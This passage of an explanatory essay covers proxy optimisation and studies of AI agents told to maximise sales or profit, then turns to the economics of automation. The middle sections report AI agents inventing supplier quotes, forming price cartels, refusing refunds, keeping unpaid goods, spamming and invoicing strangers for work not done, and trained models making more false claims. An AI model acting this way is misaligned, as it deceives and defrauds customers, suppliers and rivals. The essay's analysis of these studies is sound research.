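The answer is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. The threshold is v, and w is slightly above the average welfare that comes from pursuing an arbitrary goal. p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. When p is small, the goal has to identify many safe outcomes, because the system will probably be unable to bring about any single one.

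Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need millions or billions of them. But if v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The conclusion that safe goals are impractical therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. A system that learned that a blackout in Leeds is bad would have learned nothing about a blackout in Lyon. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the information needed could still be enormous, because outcomes in a group tend to be unreachable together. But they still treat the groups as unrelated, while people's wishes are much more regular than that, and language models learn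 from a vast amount of writing about them. The theorem is a good reason not to trust a very powerful optimiser with a short list of targets, but it is far from proof that catastrophe is the normal result.

### Limiting the optimiser and revising the proxy

In both the platform and grid examples, it seems better to stop before the proxy reaches its maximum. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, an AI whose goal contains very little information can still leave people better off than an ignorant system would, if it is kept close enough to its default behaviour. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the top one.

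It is hard to know when to stop optimising. In the platform example, the best point to stop is when the proxy reaches 10 out of a possible 14.1, but we know this only because the example includes a formula for welfare. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers still need to limit optimisation.

Another approach is to limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system leaves every neglected attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in welfare. How much this helps depends on how much waste the system can remove. The platform that starts with C and D at 7 has no spare resources, so the restricted system can do nothing and welfare stays at 16. The badly run platform, with everything at 3, could raise A and B to 6.4 each without changing C and D, which would raise welfare from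 12 to 18.8. In practice, the designer would also have to prevent side effects on things she did not think to list.

A proxy that can be revised doesn't have to be right the first time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend choosing the attributes that currently add most to welfare for the resources they use, letting the system improve those for a short time, and then choosing again. At the start, the platform gains seven times as much from a little more A or B as from the same resources spent on C or D. Once all four reach 5, A and B no longer have this advantage, and the system should stop.

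Combining revision with limits on side effects works even better. Suppose the system first optimises A + C while B and D stay fixed. A rises from 1 to 5 and C falls from 7 to 5. The system then optimises B + D while A and C stay fixed, and after these two rounds the platform reaches its maximum welfare of 20.

These guarantees need someone who can see all the attributes and judge which currently matter most. When the guarantee relies on revision alone, the system must also not waste resources or interfere with revisions to its goal, and it must change the world slowly compared with how often people make those revisions. If a system could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

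A platform can revise its proxy every week in response to users' complaints, but a regulator would have to make the revisions in the case of the factory's smoke.

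## What AI systems do when told to raise sales, profit or engagement

The theory of proxies assumes an optimiser that ignores everything outside its goal, but developers train language models to be honest and helpful before anyone gives them a sales target. Researchers have been testing how honest and helpful the models remain when given such a target, mostly in simulated markets but sometimes with real customers and money.

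### Training models on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time and picked one.

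El and Zou used two training methods. In the "winners only" method, the model learns to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced them. In the "winners and comments" method, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. They then had the trained and untrained models compete, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to look for false claims and other problems.

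According to their abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But nobody bought anything. The 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of wins exceeded 50%. The two figures also come from different versions of Llama. The version that won most often had learned from winners only, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all belong to one model. This table matches each gain with the same model's false claims:

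| Task | Model and training method | Contests won | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, winners only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, winners only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, winners and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, winners only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
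| Social media | Qwen, winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the checks found the same rate before and after training. The social media result for Qwen is much more reliable. Its false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, and all three checks gave similar numbers. In one example, a trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78, the figure in the article, to 80.

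In two cases, success and false claims did not rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false. After training, Qwen's sales pitches were false 57% more often but won hardly any more contests. El and Zou treat false claims as a by-product of competing for an audience. The Qwen sales result suggests that some come from the training itself, which may make a model less likely to stick to its source even when the audience doesn't reward false claims.

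The harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by biography, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of the four trained models.

The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout, so the rises are more worrying than their size suggests. A firm that tells a model to be honest and then trains it on sales can't count on the model to follow that instruction.

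El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches by Llama, one from before training and one from after. The people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as in the simulation. False claims can't explain much of this preference. If GPT-4o's count of 2.6% is right, about 24 of the 925 trained pitches contained a false claim. Even if all 24 had won, that would be only 12 more wins than an even split, and the trained model had 58 more. The model apparently learned mostly how to write more appealing pitches.

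### Buyers who can send things back

One of the trained models described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Simulated buyers never receive the product, but a real buyer who finds that the case is hard plastic can return it, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere, all of which cost the seller money. El and Zou also suggest that real users might penalise invented claims.

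Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer randomly chose which customers would get a version of its service with generative AI, or in one experiment which products, and left prices unchanged. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two were consultants to it. Five of the experiments have detailed sales data:

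| Use of generative AI | What the comparison group got | Sales | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% | No clear change |
| Interpreting searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | No clear change |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Marketing notifications | Human-written messages | No clear change | −11.4% |
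| Titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | No clear change | No data |

The chatbot's 16.3% figure is flattering because the comparison group got no help. In another test, customers who had the chatbot with human staff as backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human staff, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. The gains came from more people buying, while the average purchase stayed about the same. Inexperienced shoppers responded most. They probably have the most to gain from better information, but they may also be the easiest to persuade.

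Returns help to separate the two explanations. If AI-written descriptions had led people to buy things they didn't want, returns should have risen, but they fell, and customers' ratings didn't fall. The drop in returns after marketing notifications is harder to believe. Only about 40% of the treated customers were sent AI-written messages, so returns would have had to fall by more than a quarter among buyers who got them, which is a lot to expect from a line of text on a phone.

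Fang and colleagues warn that higher sales may not mean customers are better off, and that people may keep disappointing goods when returning them is a nuisance. Half the buyers in the product-description experiment spent about $7 or less, and many people would rather throw away a bad $7 phone case than post it abroad.

These results don't contradict *Moloch's Bargain*. Fang and colleagues measured what happened when a retailer added AI to a task. They don't describe the retailer repeatedly training the AI on the messages that sold best, which is how the false claims arose in El and Zou's experiments. A retailer that did this and counted only sales might still end up with false claims. If it subtracted returned orders from its target, returns of the silicone watch case would count against the model that wrote the pitch.

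One of the other two experiments concerned chargebacks, in which a buyer asks her bank or card company to take a payment back from the seller. Sellers had left more than half of these disputes unanswered. An AI agent that argued the sellers' side raised their success rate by 15%, according to the retailer's own analysts. Some of the buyers who lost were presumably making dishonest claims, but others may have had a fair complaint, and defeating either kind raises the success rate. An AI system that gets better at defeating complaints also weakens one of the checks that keep sellers honest.

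### What users click and what they say they want

People can't return a misleading post, and may never find out it misled them. Social media companies see what users click, like and share, and AI ranking systems choose posts partly by predicting this engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether users want the posts these systems choose.

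"Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media" reports a February 2023 survey in which about 800 Twitter users judged posts chosen for them by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but did not prefer the ranked political posts.

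The ranking therefore partly worked. People liked the posts it selected better than those in an unsorted list, except in politics, where clicks were a poor guide to what they said they wanted. Clicks and survey answers are both imperfect evidence of preferences. Someone may stop to read an insult and wish she hadn't, or tell a researcher that she wants calmer political posts and then scroll past them.

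Milli and colleagues also estimated that a feed ranked by users' stated preferences would contain less anger and hostility, but more of the remaining political posts would come from the user's own side. A better proxy for what people want from each post could still leave them with a narrower view of politics.

Dropping the engagement target altogether also has disappointing results. Andrew Guess and colleagues switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes hardly changed.

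A more selective change did somewhat better. In a 2025 paper in Science, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-order the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democracy. Over ten days, moving these posts down the feed made users' feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and moving them up had the opposite effect. The effect is small, like the gain in wellbeing among people who left Facebook for a month, and the experiment was too short to show whether it would last.

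X didn't have to co-operate with that experiment, so it didn't have to accept any loss of engagement. The possibility of such a loss is the main reason to doubt that platforms would adopt these rankings voluntarily.

### AI agents running a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models a whole business to run rather than just adverts to write. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model operates a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers by email. Some suppliers are dishonest, according to Epoch AI's page on the test. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

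Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 became the best-known case in February 2026. Inc. reported that it organised a price cartel among rivals, including models from Google and OpenAI, and invented competing quotes to push a supplier's prices down. The price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

Results from later models are mixed. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels and gave up the deceptive tactics, but also earned less. Conduct worsened the next month with Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 then set a record balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have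 led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models that the company tested in September. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still deceived suppliers. In one run it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower figures. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up.

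Such tactics are not necessary for a high score, at least in this simulation. GPT-6 Astra holds the record, at $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, made $14,428. Among Anthropic's models, better behaviour has twice gone with lower earnings. In one of these cases, Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. This is weak evidence that honesty reduces earnings, because each model had only five or six runs and the models differ in many other ways.

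A dollar earned by keeping the machine well stocked adds as much to the score as a dollar gained by inventing a quote or refusing a refund, even though the last two only take money from somebody else.

These suppliers and customers are also software, and the models may partly treat the test as a game. Tests with real money have gone differently. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began invoicing strangers instead, for a total of $12,431 of work it hadn't done. The company voided all the invoices. Most of the models chose to stay paused for much of the time.

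The agents plainly behaved badly, but their victims mostly did not comply. Email providers blocked the spam, and one recipient complained about it in public. In Vending-Bench, a false quote often works because the simulated supplier accepts it as true. Real businesses are used to dealing with dishonest people and are probably harder to fool, but an agent that sends thousands of invoices needs only a few people to pay without checking.

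In December 2026 Andon Labs ran its own real-money test with stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within a day, and could not contact strangers to sell to them. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 12 sales across the 15 businesses, and every business lost money.

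Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge any business, since most new shops lose money in their first week. Still, the ranking by profit did not reflect how many customers each model had served. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, even though it made no sales. Claude's businesses ranked lower because they lost an average of $203, although they made 11 of the 12 sales.

### Price wars and planted fraud

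Markets full of AI agents could also produce bad outcomes that no single agent is pursuing. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which five AI-run firms sell the same product for a year. Each unit costs a firm $1, and each day about 30 customers compare a few firms' prices and buy from the cheapest.

In the same simulated market, where customers compared three firms, the results depended on which AI model ran the firms. Over three simulated years, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt because they kept undercutting each other until they were selling below cost. The survivors then raised their prices to more than three times cost. Ten firms run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and they charged just under twice cost.

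The results were worse when customers could compare all five firms. With every model, more than 65% of firms failed, even when all five were told to keep their prices above cost. Part of the reason is how Karten and colleagues built the market. If every customer sees every price and buys from the cheapest firm, the other four sell nothing that day but still pay their overheads. Under the paper's formula, each firm also loses 5% of its cash in tax every day. Few real shops would survive such a tax, which would shrink $500 of savings to less than $40 in fifty days.

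Karten and colleagues expect the complexity of real markets to make these failures worse. It seems at least as likely to make them milder, because real shops differ in location, quality and service, and so keep some customers when a rival is cheaper.

Karten and colleagues' second market tests how well AI buyers resist deception. Twelve sellers offer used cars, and a single fraudster controls some of them and describes poor cars as good ones. A poor car is worth $5,000 to the buyer. If she pays $45,000 because the listing calls it mint, sales revenue rises by $45,000 and she is $40,000 worse off. Even when nine of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, AI buyers kept the fraudster's share of revenue to between 10% and 17%. They did this partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten a round to six, so honest sellers lost trade too. Because the researchers programmed the fraud, the results do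 not show whether a profit goal would produce it.

The researchers then trained a small model (9 billion parameters) to keep both markets healthy. In the price-war market it held its price near $2, and the share of untrained rivals that survived alongside it rose from zero to 68%. It beat far larger models on a combined score for stability, honesty, welfare and profit, which is unsurprising because only it had been trained for these markets. The experiment shows that developers can train for this behaviour, and that one steady firm can help to stabilise its competitors.

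A competition regulator might view this less favourably. If five firms share 30 customers a day equally and each pays $2 in daily overheads, a firm breaks even at a price of about $1.33, ignoring the tax on cash. A steady price of $2 is about 50% higher. Customers pay less than they would if only one firm survived, but considerably more than the goods cost to sell.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

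In a 2020 paper in the American Economic Review, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. They were not told to co-operate and could not communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Sara Fish and colleagues later found similar results with language models.

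Why this can be stable is easiest to see with two sellers who both charge a high price unless one of them undercuts, after which both charge the competitive price for ever. Each values a dollar of profit in the next round at δ dollars now. Sticking to the high price pays if:

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

Here C is a seller's profit per round when both keep prices high, D is her profit in the one round when she undercuts, and N is her profit per round under ordinary competition. If these are $10, $14 and $6, δ must be at least 0.5 for high prices to last. A seller who values a dollar earned next round at 30 cents today (δ = 0.3) will undercut, and a patient rival who expects this has no reason to keep her price high.

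Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this reasoning with agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to maximise short-term profit. Two long-term agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, compared with 10% for a long-term agent and a short-term one. The gap was 7% when one agent could see less of its rival's price history and so couldn't reliably detect and punish undercutting. It was between 2% and 8% when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program.

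Real firms use different software, data and planning horizons, which is good news for their customers, but there are exceptions. Pairing a large and a small version of the same model left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Adding a third patient agent raised the figure to 36%, and it fell to 3% only with five. Many local markets have fewer than five sellers. Keppo and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

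The price wars in Karten and colleagues' *Agent Bazaar* don't necessarily contradict these findings, because the two markets work differently. In *Agent Bazaar*, customers always choose the cheapest firm they see, so a firm can win them over by cutting its price by one cent. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a small cut attracts only some of the rival's customers, so firms have less reason to undercut each other.

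Differences between models may protect customers less when agents can talk to each other. Keppo and colleagues' agents saw only numbers, while those in Vending-Bench could send emails, and Opus 4.6 used them to bring other companies' models into its cartel. A regulator could at least use those emails as evidence of an agreement. Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly punishes agreements between firms, and two agents that keep prices high just by watching each other may never make an agreement.

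## Whether output still reaches people when firms automate their jobs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms may lay off more people than even their owners would like, because they would struggle to hold each other back from replacing staff with AI. Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement because each can watch the other's prices and punish a cut. Employers would find this kind of restraint much harder, since a firm can't easily see how far a rival has automated, and a rival that has bought the software and dismissed the staff has little reason to reverse course.

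### The layoff trap

The trap exists because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with software keeps the whole saving, but every firm she used to buy from loses some of her spending. If she split her spending equally among ten firms, including her employer, the other nine bear nine-tenths of the lost sales.

In the model, firms in one industry make the same product and choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. The wage minus the cost of AI for the same task is the saving, s. Each further task is harder to hand over than the last, and k measures how quickly this friction grows. The industry also loses some spending, ℓ, for each task it automates:

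ℓ = share of wages spent in the industry × share of lost income that nothing replaces × wage

A firm in an industry of N equal firms bears only 1/N of that loss, so it automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3. Workers spend half their wages on the industry's product, new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost income, and k is 1. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The table gives the results for each job that existed before automation:

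| Who decides | Tasks automated | Change in profit | Workers' income | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody automates | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All firms together | 35% | +0.061 | 0.755 | −0.123 |
| Two rivals | 52.5% | +0.046 | 0.633 | −0.184 |
| Very many rivals | 70% | 0 | 0.51 | −0.245 |

With these numbers, when very many firms compete, each automates 70% of its tasks, twice the share their owners would choose together. Their profits end up the same as before AI, because half the savings on wages are spent on installing the software and the other half go to lower prices. Firms that foresee this still automate 70%, because each earns more that way whatever its rivals do. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because all the lost spending would come out of its own sales.

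A basic income would not change this choice. Paying everyone the same sum would raise the industry's sales, but a firm deciding whether to automate one more task would still compare the same saving with the same small share of the lost spending. A tax on profits would not change the choice either, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit will still try to maximise that profit.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task, equal to the spending that rivals lose. With very many firms, the tax is 0.35, which halves the saving from automation and reduces the automated share to 35%. They say payments only to people who lose their jobs would also help, because these replace lost spending, but a universal basic income would not help. They acknowledge that the tax office would need to know how much each firm had automated, and that firms might move the work abroad.

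The tax only partly protects workers. Its target of 35% is the best level for the owners, and workers still lose about a quarter of their income at that level. If the government gave workers all the revenue, which is 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 per job, it would make up half of that loss.

### How much of the loss is real

In the basic model, AI does each task exactly as well as a worker, so the industry makes the same number of goods however much it automates. When workers have less to spend, the price falls until all the goods are sold. The losses that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report are money lost by owners and workers, and don't account for what buyers gain from the lower price.

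When a very large number of competing firms raise the share of jobs they automate from 35% to 70%, owners lose 0.061 per job and workers lose 0.245, for a combined loss of 0.306. Buyers pay 0.1225 less for the same goods, so 40% of that loss goes to them through lower prices. The other 60%, about 0.184, is wasted because firms spend it on putting AI into tasks where it is hard to install. This split assumes that the new jobs produce as much as they pay, that the price of AI reflects real costs, and that dismissed workers' free time has no value.

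Workers also buy the industry's products, but the lower price doesn't fully make up for their lost income. The industry produces as much as before, and people outside it, whose incomes haven't fallen, now buy more of its output. A laid-off worker may therefore be much poorer even though the economy as a whole has lost fairly little.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a worker does. Firms then automate even more, because each hopes to take customers from the others, and they move further from the level of automation that would be best for them as a group. But the extra output makes goods cheaper, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure "understates the real consumption gains". Their model is therefore better evidence that firms will cut too many jobs than that automation will leave a country poorer.

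The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the gap narrows but usually remains, because an owner's spending also benefits rivals. They think a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since layoffs in one reduce spending in all of them. This seems to overlook owners' extra spending and investment, which would also reach other industries. For example, a café could lose lunch sales to laid-off workers while a builder gained an order for a data centre.

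### A smaller share of a larger output

Workers can earn more even as their share of output falls, because the average wage is the labour share multiplied by the value of output per hour. If an hour of work produces $100 and the labour share is 60%, the wage is $60. If automation cuts the share to 54%, the wage rises to $64.80 when output per hour reaches $120, but falls to $56.70 when it reaches only $105. Output per hour has to grow by more than 11% to offset that cut.

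Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, think automation usually increases output enough to raise wages even as labour's share of output falls. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. When the labour share is above that level, automation lowers the share and raises wages. They estimate that the share is above it in all 12 rich countries they examined. In the US, a 1% fall in the share (say from 60% to 59.4%) would raise the average wage by 2.4%, and they attribute 15.7% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

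These estimates are shakier than the proof. In the simplest version of their formula, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work, a 1% fall in the labour share changes the wage by about:

(λ × ln k − 1)%

With a labour share of 0.6 and $100 of capital per hour, the wage rises by 1.8%. If a statistician records the same capital in thousands of dollars, capital per hour (k) becomes 0.1 and the wage falls by 2.4%, although the economy is the same. Choosing a unit therefore amounts to assuming how much extra output automation brings, which is the question in dispute.

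Autor and Kausik make an important exception for cases where the labour share falls because firms face less competition. Wages then fall too, because nothing has made an hour of work more productive. They also warn that wages can fall in some industries even when the average wage rises, and that inequality will rise because few people own much capital.

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) show how an average can obscure some workers' losses. Their model has three groups of workers. Pay for people who build AI, such as software architects, grows faster than GDP. Pay for people whom AI helps but can't replace, such as nurses, grows as fast as GDP. People whom AI can replace, such as routine coders, keep working but move to other tasks at lower pay, because they now compete with software that keeps getting cheaper.

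Since total output grows, taxes could leave every group better off. If the aim is only to keep replaceable workers at their old standard of living, the tax on AI builders first rises and then falls, because the same help eventually takes a smaller share of the builders' growing pay. If everyone is to gain in the same proportion, the tax has to keep rising. A tax on the profits of a single dominant AI company would not raise enough at first, because those profits start out smaller than the workers' losses.

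### If machines could do every job

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) what would happen if AI could do any work given enough computing power. According to Bara's summary in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), wages would move towards the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP would approach zero.

Workers wouldn't necessarily be poor if labour's share of income fell close to zero. An accountant could charge no more per hour than the cost of the computing that would replace her, but that cost might be high if the computing had other valuable uses. Labour's share would fall mainly because computing, and output with it, could keep growing while the number of people didn't. If total wages rose from 60 out of a GDP of 100 to 90 out of a GDP of 9,000, workers would earn 50% more but receive only 1% of all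 income.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh had been more pessimistic about wages in their 2024 simulations. Wages could rise as long as firms accumulated machines quickly enough relative to the pace of automation, but they collapsed once machines could do everything. Machines reached that point after 20 years in one scenario and five in another.

Bara objects that physical work is much harder to automate than office work. In his example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of office work. With computing growing by 22% a year, AI takes over office work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income, and they keep that share permanently if machines never become able to do some essential physical task.

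The 92-year figure depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If computing doubled every year, the same calculation would give 27 years, and better software would shorten that further. The figure of one half is also an assumption, because Bara's formula fixes how income divides between physical and office work. If the two were poor substitutes, physical work would limit total output, and the people doing it would eventually receive nearly all the income. If they were good substitutes, labour's share would shrink towards zero. His argument does show that office workers could lose their advantage long before plumbers do, but an accountant in her fifties may not be able to retrain as a plumber.

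The speed of job losses matters as much to workers as their final extent. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) expect jobs to disappear gradually while AI works alongside people in mixed firms, but suddenly if firms made up almost entirely of AI start to outcompete the others. In their model, the sudden losses come when AI agents become good enough at working together.

People can compete with AI for some time before that, because different people are good at different things. In one example, six coders working together produce 5.0 units each. When six equally specialised writers join them and the twelve form two mixed teams, each person produces 13.8 units. Such a team can outperform AI that is better than the average person at every task.

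In 2025 tests that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks. OpenAI has since used thousands of agents to work on open mathematical problems, though its researchers still find it hard to get them to divide the work well.

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if work stopped paying, wealth would depend mostly on what people already owned. In the past, adding machinery made workers relatively scarce and pushed wages up, which limited the owners' share. Machines that fully replace workers would remove that limit, and fortunes could then compound. If capital earns 10% a year, a rich owner who saves three-quarters of that return will have 37 times as much wealth after 50 years. A poorer owner who saves a quarter will have 3.4 times as much, so the ratio between their fortunes will have grown about 11-fold.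 Trammell and Patel favour steep taxes on capital, which countries would have to co-ordinate to stop owners moving it abroad.

Heirs may squander a fortune, divide it or give it away. Governments can also own capital on behalf of their citizens. Autor and Kausik mention Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most Norwegians. But neither possibility would much help someone who has no savings and lives in a country without such a fund.

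### Whether output can be nobody's income

In February 2026, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Van Geelen and Shah, 2026), an essay about automation, alarmed Wall Street. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak. In this scenario, companies have laid off office workers and profits rose at first, but the machines that replaced the workers don't spend money on holidays or meals out. Van Geelen and Shah call the result "Ghost GDP", which they define as output that the national accounts record but that "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Brady, 2026, *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*).

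Output can't literally fail to reach anyone, because every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income. Even unsold goods count as investment in inventories, although a firm whose warehouse is filling up will soon produce less. Flight (2026) made this point in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reply written for the trading firm Citadel Securities on 24 February, arguing that if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

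The accounts can still balance while households get less. Take an economy with no government or foreign trade:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 45 |
| Profits | 40 | 85 |
| Household consumption | 70 | 60 |
| Investment | 30 | 70 |
| GDP | 100 | 130 |

Workers spend all their wages in both columns. Owners spend 10 of their profits before automation and 15 after, and invest the rest. GDP rises by 30%, but households consume 14% less. Every dollar of income still belongs to someone, but a growing share of output consists of data centres and machines. This is the early stage of what Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment, except that in this example people are also poorer.

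Flight's other arguments, which bear more directly on whether this will happen, are that owners spend or invest their profits, governments can tax them, and firms will keep their staff wherever computing costs more than wages. He thinks a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all workers while governments did nothing and investment opportunities ran out. Those conditions are stricter than necessary, because if owners simply save more than firms want to invest, sales, output and GDP will all fall together, as in any recession. Central banks and governments usually respond to recessions, which is a better reason for optimism than the accounting argument.

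### What the American figures show so far

AI is most visible in US investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. But he estimates that the increase since mid-2024 has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and GDP doesn't count imports.

Furman estimates that the rise in share prices roughly doubles the effect, to 0.6% of GDP, and that together they have lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The estimates come from the Federal Reserve's economic model and leave out any productivity gains. Meanwhile, other investment has fallen. Spending on building factories, for example, fell by 22% in a year.

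Productivity has risen, but probably not because of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and they think the recent improvement mostly reflects earlier causes. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the improvement. Industries that use AI more have seen faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the overall change.

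Carollo and colleagues also find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The boom has already raised prices for consumers. Demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive, and software prices have risen too. These increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

The labour share is at a record low, but most of the decline happened before ChatGPT came out in 2022. On the broader measure that Autor and Kausik use, the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but it can't have caused most of the decline.

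Profits reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, as Roytburg reports, while pay was flat or slightly down after inflation. The record profits count against the layoff trap as a description of the present, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say its distinctive sign would be mass layoffs together with falling profits. They also say that job losses have not yet reached the scale the trap requires. If the high profits come from weak competition, they are also a problem for Autor and Kausik, because the falling labour share would then belong to the exception in which wages suffer.

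### Three scenarios for 2030

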